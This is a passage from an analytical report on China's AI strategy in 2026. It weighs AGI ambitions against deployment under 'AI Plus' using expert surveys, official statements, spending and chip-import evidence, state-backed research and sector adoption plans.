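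Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, because the share of respondents expecting it reaches roughly 90% only with the "after 2120" option. That option covers every later date, so the total shows how many respondents expect strong AI at all and doesn't support the comparison. Zeng and Sun also recruited respondents partly through WeChat posts, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject.

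In a more recent international survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI by 2050, close to the earlier survey's median. But the newer survey asked when most of its own panel would agree that AGI exists, and it took place about five years later, after AI had improved enormously. Together, the surveys give no good reason to think that Chinese experts expect AGI unusually late. They also don't show what the same Chinese respondents would say now.

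Huang Tiejun, who helped Zeng and Sun reach survey participants in 2021, now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-affiliated laboratory. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he says that AGI already exists "to a certain extent", because today's large models have strong general abilities. An official who asked both Huang and one of the survey's more cautious respondents when AGI will arrive could get dates decades apart, even if the two experts agreed about what current systems can do, because they could be defining AGI differently.

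### The theory that general intelligence needs a body

Many prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models alone will produce AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "chorus" of ranking scientists who consider it unwise to rely on them. Embodied AI is a popular alternative, and *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) says that China has embraced it as a critical path to AGI.

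Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, argues that a fixed dataset, however large, can contain only what people have already expressed. People seldom write down how a wet glass feels as it begins to slip, for example, so a system trained only on text has little information about such things. A machine that acts in the world can collect new information and improve from it.

Qian describes this process as a closed loop, which Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, explained in an interview. Suppose that a robot has to plug a cable into a car's dashboard:

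1. **Perception:** Cameras show the robot the cable and the socket, and touch sensors measure how stiff the cable is. A single model combines these signals with language, such as the worker's instruction.
2. **World model:** The robot predicts what would happen if it pushed at various angles. A reasoning chatbot works through a problem in words, while a world model works through physical situations.
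3. **Action:** The robot chooses the push with the best predicted result and carries it out.
4. **Feedback:** The cable bends instead of going in. The difference between the prediction and the result becomes a training signal, which changes the model before the next attempt.

Each attempt gives the system one example of a situation, an action and its result. In a day, a thousand robots making 200 attempts each would produce 200,000 examples, and an improvement learned from them could go to every robot using the same model, so a country with many factories might have an advantage.

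Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, thinks AGI will require three stages of interaction: language models with people, software agents with virtual worlds, and robots with the physical world. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory also sees embodiment as the last stage. Embodied AI also appeals to industry for a more immediate reason. One specialist told Beijing Review (2025) that industry makes limited use of general AI because factories are three-dimensional, while most large models learn from text, images and video.

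If the theory is right, putting robots in factories would both raise productivity and help develop AGI, so deployment and frontier research would no longer be separate aims. They would still compete for chips, because learning from the feedback from deployment takes computing power.

Qian's evidence that this idea is reaching Beijing includes Zheng's lecture and the technologies the five-year plan lists alongside general AI. One of these is swarm intelligence, and Qian points to a 2025 speech on AGI in which Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua discussed swarms of agents. But the planners could have listed it without Zhang's speech, since the State Council had already made swarm intelligence a research topic in 2017 and Xi mentioned "group intelligence" at the 2018 study session.

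Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Huang regards autoregressive models, which learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, as the only path. His colleague Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, says the key ability for AGI is interacting with people in the physical world. The computer scientist Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. These positions imply different ways of spending money, but they are partly compatible, because a model could predict the next state of a room much as a language model predicts the next word.

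Companies' behaviour raises further doubts. According to Qian, nearly all the leading Chinese developers are working harder on AI that writes code, which is central to the American idea of AI improving itself through software. They may simply want better products, but they are not waiting for robots to make AGI possible. Some speakers also have a commercial motive. Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public.

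Progress in other kinds of AI could also weaken the theory. Caixin's May 2026 commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* says that the "brute-force era" of ever-larger data centres is reaching its limits, but models trained largely on text and code have kept improving quickly since then. If they reach AGI first, the embodied loop won't be the only route to general intelligence, though it may still be the best way to train a robot.

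The case for AI Plus as a route to AGI is even weaker because much of the programme involves AI that doesn't physically interact with the world. An AI phone or an agent that answers complaints gives a model little data about friction and weight. Even a factory robot that repeats one task may soon stop producing useful examples, and its owner may refuse to share the data.

### Zhu Songchun presents AI Plus

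Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, works on both AGI and AI Plus. In a brochure that the World Robot Conference posted online in July 2026, the institute invites researchers to look for a grand unified theory of AI and create general intelligent agents. In an interview with Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu argued that China should try several approaches at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from little data, instead of copying America's reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power, and his institute would benefit if officials agreed.

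In October 2026, Zhu hosted an episode of a People's Daily programme about AI Plus. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) recounts its three stories:

- In Chongqing, an AI assistant takes residents' requests around the clock for a community office with few staff.
- At an asphalt factory in Shandong, where experienced workers used to check equipment by listening, touching and smelling, a model now adjusts production settings. Manual operations in the control room have fallen by more than 80%.
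- A Chinese weather-warning system, MAZU, provides forecasts to more than 50 countries through the cloud.

AGI appears in the article only in the name of Zhu's institute, but his comments overlap with his research. He called the Chongqing assistant an example of "social intelligence" in practice, and said industrial AI turns workers' experience into abilities that models can reuse. A scientist who thinks machines must learn from human society could see both projects as small steps towards AGI.

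Zhu's appearance fits Qian's account of scientists who present AGI research in the state's preferred language. People's Daily may also have wanted a famous scientist who sits on China's top political advisory body to promote an economic programme. Nothing in the article suggests that data from the asphalt factory goes to Zhu's institute or any other AGI laboratory, so the episode shows that an AGI researcher is willing to promote AI Plus, but not that officials designed it to produce AGI.

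### Official language in 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that 29 countries had signed an agreement the day before to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. Xi was trying to win support for it, especially among developing countries, and offered 5,000 training places, centres for AI applications with six regional groups, and the MAZU early-warning system for 30 countries.

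Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan says Chinese policymakers generally think of AI this way. Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He said that AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one, which resembles what the embodied AI researchers say, but he then talked about upgrading old industries and developing new ones. He wanted AI to be a "trusted tool" that was "always under human control".

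In September, Beijing had to respond after US officials used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" when they briefed reporters on a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump. Three days after Beijing replied, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to adopt the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order gave regulators 60 days to define it. The Americans were renaming all AI, so accepting the term would not have meant agreeing that machines had surpassed people.

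China did not adopt the American term "super intelligence". In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says that Beijing respects the American choice and that AI is still advancing. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) has a fuller translation, in which the spokesperson expresses respect for the American "formulation" but still uses "artificial intelligence". The reply, which contains no forecast, avoided an argument over a word just after the two presidents had agreed to hold an AI dialogue and, as Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) reported, to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

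The scholar Jiang Yuhao was less polite. In a Chinese policy journal, he argued that a new name would not solve three problems, which ChinaTechNews summarises:

- **The productivity paradox:** Companies have spent heavily on AI, but the gains are mostly confined to the technology sector.
- **Polanyi's paradox:** People know more than they can put into words, so AI struggles with the unwritten skills that factory work requires.
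- **The innovation paradox:** A few large companies control research and prefer to replace workers instead of helping them.

Jiang presents AI Plus as a better approach because small firms and workers can combine open-source models with their own knowledge of a trade. His criticism gives a reason to prefer applications even if AI is advancing fast. But his second problem, that AI cannot learn unwritten skills, applies to AI Plus as much as to American ambitions. If he is right, AI should struggle in an asphalt factory where workers relied on touch and smell, yet People's Daily presented that factory as a success three weeks later. Jiang was writing as a scholar, so the disagreement does not show a split within the government.

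Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

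China's warnings about AI have become stronger since 2018. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, also writing for DigiChina, noted that 2025 was the first time the leadership had called the risks "unprecedented". They considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed dangers from the most advanced AI systems. The Qiushi article of November 2026 warned about an intelligence explosion, which shows that such dangers are now an acceptable subject in the Party's theory journal. Some people in the Chinese system may well be taking very powerful AI more seriously than before.

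The leadership's public language is harder to interpret as a sign that leaders have changed their forecast for AGI. Xi used the phrase "always under human control" in his July speech, four months before it appeared in China's account of the Shenzhen talks. The phrase could come from a government that expects AGI by 2030 or from one that is worried about autonomous weapons and unreliable software.

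## Where money, chips and state-backed research go

Spending and chip policy are harder to fake than promises to keep AI under human control, which leaders can make without giving anything up. But many of the best-known figures for China's AI spending are announcements or forecasts, and some of them include the same money.

### What the state has promised

The largest commitment by a single state body came from the state-owned Bank of China, which in January 2025 pledged 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to AI over five years, or some $28 billion a year, through equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. According to ChinaTalk, the money is for chips, data and algorithms, but also for combining AI with robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis.

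The bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated hubs as a priority. ChinaTalk's Believer concludes that much of the money will go into centralised computing power, while the Skeptic doubts that cautious state bankers would bet on AGI. A loan to a data centre doesn't show whether the money supports AGI or applications, since the tenants decide what to run there. The bank is also giving up much less than 1 trillion yuan, because borrowers have to repay the loans.

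The third round of the national semiconductor fund has $47 billion to invest in Chinese chipmaking. Spread evenly over five years, that would be about $9 billion a year. A national AI investment fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), but the semiconductor fund is one of its investors, so adding the two would count some money twice.

Much larger figures circulate for data centres. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a five-year plan worth 2 trillion yuan. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a national network that would run on 80% Chinese technology. Trivium China (2026) points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, when the NDRC, MIIT and the national data bureau issued guidelines on data infrastructure. They projected that the build-out would "drive" about 2 trillion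 yuan of investment in total, which is an estimate of all spending, including by private companies, and not a budget.

The NDRC has since cited a projection twice as large, about 4 trillion yuan for computing infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*. This averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than analysts expect a small group of Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, so the projection almost certainly includes company money. Beijing also aims to quadruple the country's AI computing capacity by 2030, with healthcare, finance and transport among the intended uses, according to China Money Network's *China’s Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026).

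### How companies compare with the state and with America

The consultancy Rhodium Group studied 13 Chinese companies, including technology giants, telecommunications operators and AI developers. Its report *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China's AI capital spending will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and reach about $193 billion in 2027. It estimates that the Chinese build-out is 15 to 20% of the American level. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion in 2026 but only $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

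When Brookings compared the two countries, the four largest American cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Moody's later estimated that six American companies would spend more than $785 billion.

| Commitment or forecast | Whose money | Amount | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third semiconductor fund | State investors | $47 billion | $9 billion, if invested evenly over five years |
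| Bank of China programme | State-owned bank, including loans | 1 trillion yuan over five years | $28 billion |
| January 2025 data-infrastructure projection | State and companies | 2 trillion yuan over five years | $60 billion |
| NDRC computing projection | Probably state and companies | 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | $120 billion |
| Rhodium's forecast for Chinese AI | Companies, some of them state-owned | 932 billion yuan in 2026 | $139 billion |
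| Four American cloud companies | Private companies | $650 billion in 2026 | $650 billion |

The rows overlap, because a company can use a Bank of China loan to build a data centre that also appears in Rhodium's forecast. Even without adjusting for this, the two clearly state-funded programmes total about $37 billion a year, roughly 6% of what the four American companies announced, and nothing in the table is comparable to a state-funded Manhattan Project.

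Company accounts are firmer evidence than forecasts. *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, up 60%, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In three months, the two companies spent about two thirds of what the Bank of China promised for a whole year. Some of this went on land and general computing, but most of the growth was for AI.

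State and private money are not clearly separate. The state owns China's big telecommunications operators, and private companies borrow from state banks. 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), which summarizes Rhodium's report, says that Chinese technology giants pay for their expansion from operating cash flow and bank loans, whereas American ones are turning to the bond market. It adds that 54.3% of computing projects involve finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it over time. Lower levels of government also provide much of the state's help. CSIS says that 80% of the competition for industrial subsidies in China takes place locally.

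### Is money the constraint?

Chinese companies are finding this pace hard to afford. Tencent's free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, mainly because it prepaid for large amounts of computing power. Alibaba's was negative 34.5 billion yuan, and its chief executive said changing rules on computing exports might lead the company to reduce its planned long-term investment. All of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report combined.

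*China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that finance will probably be more decisive than chips in the long run. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes the founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab most openly committed to AGI, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

A shortage of money at DeepSeek or Tencent doesn't mean that China as a whole is short of money, so this evidence for the constraint reading is weaker than it seems. AI will account for only 1.5 to 2% of the country's total investment by 2027, according to 虎嗅网's summary, so Beijing could in principle double AI spending by redirecting about 2% of that total. It controls the largest banks and has redirected credit on a bigger scale before, first to property and then to manufacturing.

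Some investment in China is already shifting to information services and microchips. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that investment in these sectors rose sharply in the first seven months of 2026 while total investment fell. It attributes the increase mainly to large online companies building data centres. The state has evidently tolerated this boom and helped finance it, but it has not ordered the banks to cover the costs of the companies closest to the frontier.

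Beijing's restraint in funding frontier AI could mean that it does not value the technology enough to pay for it, or that officials see no point in lending more when companies can't buy enough advanced chips. The plausibility of the second explanation depends on whether Beijing tries to obtain the chips available to it and how it uses the ones it has.

### Scattered chips and large tenants

The chips that train a frontier model have to work closely together, so a country with a million of them spread over hundreds of sites could still be unable to train such a model quickly. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued that China was in roughly this position.

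In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres belonging to over 60 operators. They put China's capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts for the United States at the end of 2026, but note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. They found that a single company leases about a fifth of the national total, and they reject the common assumption that Chinese data centres are largely empty.

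China has about 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States, measured in gigawatts, but by Rhodium's estimate it spends 15 to 20% as much on AI. This gap probably exists partly because gigawatts measure electricity, which also powers ordinary servers and less efficient chips, and because the total includes data centres built before the AI boom. The largest tenant may use most of its capacity to serve chatbot and video users from many sites, so its capacity doesn't show that it has a giant training cluster.

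The state's own contribution is more scattered. Since 2022, the national "East Data, West Computing" project has encouraged data centres in regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the result as a stage the government builds across the country for companies to compete on. Local governments then built many centres of their own, often with little idea of who would use them.

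On 25 November 2026, the Party used an article in Study Times, the newspaper of its Central Party School, to criticise local governments for buying land and chips without finding out what customers needed, according to Radar Digital. Many of the chips were too weak for large language models, so China had too much low-end computing power and too little of the advanced kind. Equipment filled 71.4% of the country's server racks at the end of June, though a full rack can still contain idle chips. The article repeated Xi's October warning against disorderly expansion in technology sectors.

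This supports the Skeptic's description of the chips but weakens his explanation that they are scattered because of a lack of belief in AGI. If the leadership dislikes the scatter too, it is weak evidence of what the leadership wants. The "call-and-response" system explains the scatter better, because a mayor gains more from opening a computing centre in his own city than from sending money to one in another province.

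The proposed national network would not by itself pool chips for frontier training. The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) describes it as a set of interconnected computing hubs. Such links let a hospital in Shanghai run its software on spare servers in Gansu. They are much less useful for training a single model, because chips would sit idle while data travelled between distant hubs. For a giant training run, a state would do better to concentrate its best chips at one or two sites, and there is no good public evidence that Beijing has done so.

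### Beijing's limits on Nvidia's H200

For most of 2026, Beijing accepted far fewer advanced chips than it could have had. Washington had restricted exports since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. A rule allowing case-by-case export licences followed in January 2026 (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Chinese alternatives do not yet match the H200 for training AI models, although it is not Nvidia's newest chip.

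By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Levi Li (2026) found in mid-July that deliveries were still negligible even though more buyers had licences (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under individual Chinese import permits. He adds that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

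Reuters reported in early November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, with total approvals possibly below 200,000, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

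The figure of 600,000 is uncertain. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If that money had paid for the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost only $4,000, while a weaker Nvidia product that Chinese companies ordered in 2026 has a list price of more than $11,000. Either much of the stockpile was not part of those sales, or Reuters' sources overestimated it. The evidence of Beijing's reluctance doesn't depend on this number, though. If all ten companies had licences for 100,000 chips each, Washington was prepared to allow sales of up to a million, and Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit less than a fifth of that.

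The opportunity may now have gone. On 16 November, Washington issued new rules that also restrict Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad. The next day, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jensen Huang returned as chief executive later that month. Because Nvidia had also withdrawn, any lack of imports after mid-November is much weaker evidence about Beijing.

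### Why Beijing might refuse good chips

By Chan's test, a government racing to AGI would have taken every H200 on offer. American companies have built clusters of around 100,000 chips. Even the 200,000 H200s that Beijing reportedly considered would have been enough for two such clusters if combined. Distributing them to rival companies 10,000 at a time makes little sense if the goal is to reach AGI first.

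Brookings shares the usual explanation, which is that China limits imports to keep customers for its own chipmakers and become self-reliant. Yu describes other measures with the same aim: rules on government purchasing, tax breaks, and informal guidance to state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. A government with this aim accepts weaker computing power now so that no foreign supplier can cut it off later. Washington's reversal in November will probably strengthen the case for self-reliance among Chinese officials.

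But self-reliance doesn't fully explain the refusal. Chips already installed in China keep working after a new export ban, so a buyer who expects a ban has a reason to stock up. Chinese companies seem to have reasoned this way, since by late October an eight-chip H200 server was selling unofficially for over 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Beijing still refused the chips, apparently because it thought large imports of Nvidia chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers more than they would help Chinese AI labs.

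Refusing the H200 may also have done less harm than it appears. Until the new rules, Chinese companies could use advanced chips in other countries. They could also buy less powerful Nvidia products, and Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of one such product for over $35 billion. Officials may also have hoped to use the H200 as leverage in trade talks, though no one has published direct evidence of this.

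Chinese chips are improving too. In November, Alibaba told investors that its Qwen team was training its next model on chips from the company's own design unit, and that these would be fully capable of training very large models from early 2027. CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), which reports the call, also quotes Tencent's managers as saying that inference runs well on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips. Both companies were trying to reassure shareholders after the new American rules, and Alibaba does not expect large clusters of its newest chip to be in commercial use until the second quarter of 2027. If these claims are roughly right, refusing H200s in 2026 delayed Chinese labs by only a year or two.

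How much we can infer from the chip restrictions depends on these explanations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that Beijing expects AGI soon and wants to be first, and that such a government would restrict the chips 15% of the time, compared with 60% for any other government. By Bayes' rule, the restrictions then lower the 30% to about 10%. But someone who thinks that even a government racing to build AGI would fear dependence on Nvidia might raise the 15% to 40%. The restrictions would then lower the probability only to about 22%.

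Beijing's limits on H200s are hard to explain under the simple form of the constraint reading. If Beijing stressed deployment only because it lacked chips, it should have welcomed the H200s. Defenders of that reading can reply that Beijing wants chips nobody can take away, which H200s are not. This may well be true, but it makes the reading harder to test, because any refusal of foreign chips would then be consistent with it.

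Beijing's instructions on how to use the chips are weak evidence against an application-first strategy. Officials allowed only a few H200s, reserved them for training, and told companies to run finished models on Chinese hardware. Under a simple application-first policy, hospitals and factories would have had an equal claim to the best chips. The split has a technical reason, since Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training. Even so, the instructions show that officials want Chinese labs to keep training competitive models while the country builds its own chip supply.

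### State-backed research on general AI

The state also funds research that aims more directly at AGI. The clearest case is Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose work has little to do with adoption goals such as wider use of AI phones. Zhu regards natural abilities such as emotion and language as the true embodiment of human intelligence. According to Qian, the institute therefore works on robots and other embodied systems that learn by interacting with people, in the hope that they will develop their own values from human examples.

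The Shanghai Innovation Institute, another state-backed laboratory, works on something closer to the American idea of self-improving AI. In September 2025 it published research on what it called "agentic cognitive intelligence". As Qian describes it, the system has a loop with these steps:

1. An AI agent tries to complete a real task using software tools.
2. The program around the agent automatically records what it did at each step and what happened.
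3. The records go straight back into training, which changes the model.
4. The changed model tries further tasks and produces new records.

The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days without human help. An architecture is the basic design of a model, such as how its layers connect, and human AI researchers spend part of their time looking for better ones. A new design is not necessarily better, and one that works in a small test may fail in a large model. Still, the work looks like a step towards recursive self-improvement.

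Like MiniMax, the Shanghai researchers did not use that term, and instead presented their work in terms of "agentic capability" and the adoption targets of AI Plus. The connection is real, since those targets cover agents, but a project that lets AI redesign itself is very different from a health assistant for every resident. Qian does not think labs that borrow official language are hiding anything, because such work is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

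This makes it harder to judge Beijing's priorities from budgets. Spending under the name of AI Plus might include money for a laboratory working on self-improving agents. Some of the spending that looks most like frontier research, such as a large computing cluster, might mostly serve shoppers and office workers.

Local governments are also funding the collection of the kind of physical data that many Chinese scientists consider necessary for AGI. Qian reports that they have paid for "boot camps" in which hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some under remote human control, to produce training data. This fits the dual-track reading, but the robots are in training centres rather than working factories, and the same data would help a company that only wanted a robot to fold boxes. The camps therefore don't show that officials are using the rollout itself to supply frontier labs with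 data.

Qian gives no budgets for the two institutes. The only national figure in ChinaTalk's debate is for an earlier AI "megaproject", which divided about $300 million among dozens of separate research projects. The four American cloud companies planned to spend that much about every four hours in 2026. The state does back research on general AI, but that research probably receives a very small share of the money going into Chinese AI.

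### How far behind the models are

Despite the smaller budgets, the best Chinese models are close to the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that, on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

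The gap is wider in some fields. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), measured it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, so overall scores may understate the gap in harder practical work. Both estimates also leave out models that American labs have not released. Chinese state media are more confident. In August, China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) said that people in the industry widely believed a gap of six to twelve months had largely closed. It also said that benchmark scores were not the right measure of China's progress.

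Chinese labs have stayed close to American labs on a fraction of the spending, partly by making models cheaper to train and run. Brookings describes several methods. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only a few parts of its network on each piece of text, which saves computation. With "sparse attention", a model compares each word with only the most relevant parts of a long document instead of with every other word. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory the model needs. Distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models, has probably helped too.

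An article in The Wire China cites the releases of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as evidence against the idea that Chinese labs are not focused on the frontier. It attributes this mistake to people taking Beijing's emphasis on deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled". Anyone who inferred from AI Plus that China had given up on the frontier was wrong, because labs don't get within three months of the world's best model without deliberately pursuing the frontier.

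But Moonshot and Z.ai have their own aims and investors, so their models are better evidence of what their founders want than of what the Politburo wants. The state does help them by keeping electricity cheap, and several state-led funds invested in Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in March 2025. ChinaTalk judged those investments to be on the same order as the company's earlier funding, which included $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent. Sums of that size can keep a promising company going, but they are far too small to show that Beijing ranks AGI above everything else.

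Strong models also improve ordinary products, so Beijing would want them under any of the four readings. Being a few months behind makes the application-first policy easier to defend. If private labs can follow the American frontier this closely with a fifth of the money, and let anyone download their models, a government interested mainly in deployment has little reason to pay to close the remaining three-month gap.

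## What the rollout and adoption figures show

The Chinese government has followed the AI Plus Opinions with sector plans, pilot sites and cabinet reviews. AI use has grown quickly, but its benefits are harder to see. Official figures for AI use in industry range from about 11% to over 80%, depending on what officials count, and most evidence of higher productivity comes from individual plants.

### Plans for energy, factories and software

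The first sector plan, the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), came out within two weeks of the Opinions. The two agencies want AI to forecast wind and solar output, spot failing equipment before it breaks, and take over dangerous jobs in coal mines and on offshore oil rigs. MIIT and seven other agencies completed a plan for manufacturing in December 2025. In September 2026 MIIT added a plan for the software industry, which Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) summarises.

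| Sector | Deadline | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Energy** | 2027 | At least 5 specialised large models in deep use, 10 demonstration projects, 100 typical uses and 100 technical standards |
| **Manufacturing** | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses and 1,000 benchmark enterprises |
| **Software** | 2028 | AI coding tools and platforms in more than 20,000 major software companies, 100 flagship agent applications and at least 5 open-source projects |

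Most of these targets count things that officials can select or commission. A ministry can name 1,000 benchmark enterprises without changing anything at other factories, and none of the targets in the table is for higher output or lower costs. China could meet every target and still get disappointing economic results.

The manufacturing targets include general-purpose models only as tools for factories to use, and the agencies set no standard for how capable the three to five models should be. Elsewhere in the plan, in CSET's translation, they call for breakthroughs in high-end training chips and for laboratories to explore brain-inspired intelligence and world models, but they set no numerical targets for either. They also encourage local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which the local governments would have to pay for.

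Provinces and state-owned companies have responded much as Sheehan's "call-and-response" model predicts. In November 2026, the northeastern province of Jilin copied into its own AI Plus plan the national target of over 90% adoption of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar technology by 2030, according to 第一财经's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026). The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots, to bring it into the local car industry. HBS AI Institute reports that UBTECH's plant there built its first robot of a new model in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

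The agency that supervises the central government's companies has published about 100 exemplary uses of AI for them across 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. The companies have also assembled more than 1,000 datasets and built over 100 industry-specific AI models.

### Reviews and briefings in 2026

On 16 October 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that heard a progress report on AI Plus. According to Xinhua's English summary, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), the State Council wants to use China's broad industrial base, varied uses for AI and engineering strength to "drive technological innovation through practical applications". Officials were to match suppliers with users, encourage joint research and test products in pilot projects before wider release.

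This wording fits the application-first reading, and Pan Helin, an economist who advises MIIT, interpreted it that way. He told National Business Daily, in *再提“人工智能+”！* (2026), that China should put applications first and not devote itself to pure theory or to competing over the size of large models. But he also wanted real use to supply data that improves the technology, such as road data from connected cars. That is close to the dual-track idea that deployment and research support each other, though the research he had in mind was meant to improve industrial AI.

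Other documents from the same months give more weight to the frontier. A week before the October meeting, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for fully implementing AI Plus and for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology. In June, the State Council asked for faster construction of ultra-large computing clusters as well as large-scale commercial use, according to a Xinhua report from that month, also titled *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). By then, China had begun using its first cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI processors, which could serve either aim.

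The NDRC's briefing of 28 August is more relevant to the dual-track reading. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said the agency would set up training grounds for embodied AI to relieve the field's "data hunger" and collect high-quality data from real robots. Companies that build models for robots would use this data, along with access to real workplaces, to explore several technical approaches, including world models. Xinhua's *推动机器人落地应用 促进集成电路产业高质量发展* (2026) reports that the aim is for robots to improve through use in real settings.

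So officials have planned at least one way for deployment to supply model developers with the physical data that the embodied theory of AGI requires. But Li did not mention AGI, and the uses she listed were in manufacturing, medicine, consumer services and public safety. She also warned local governments against all rushing into robotics at once. The plan is better evidence for the dual-track reading than the robot "boot camps" alone, but a government that only wanted useful robots would also have good reason to adopt it.

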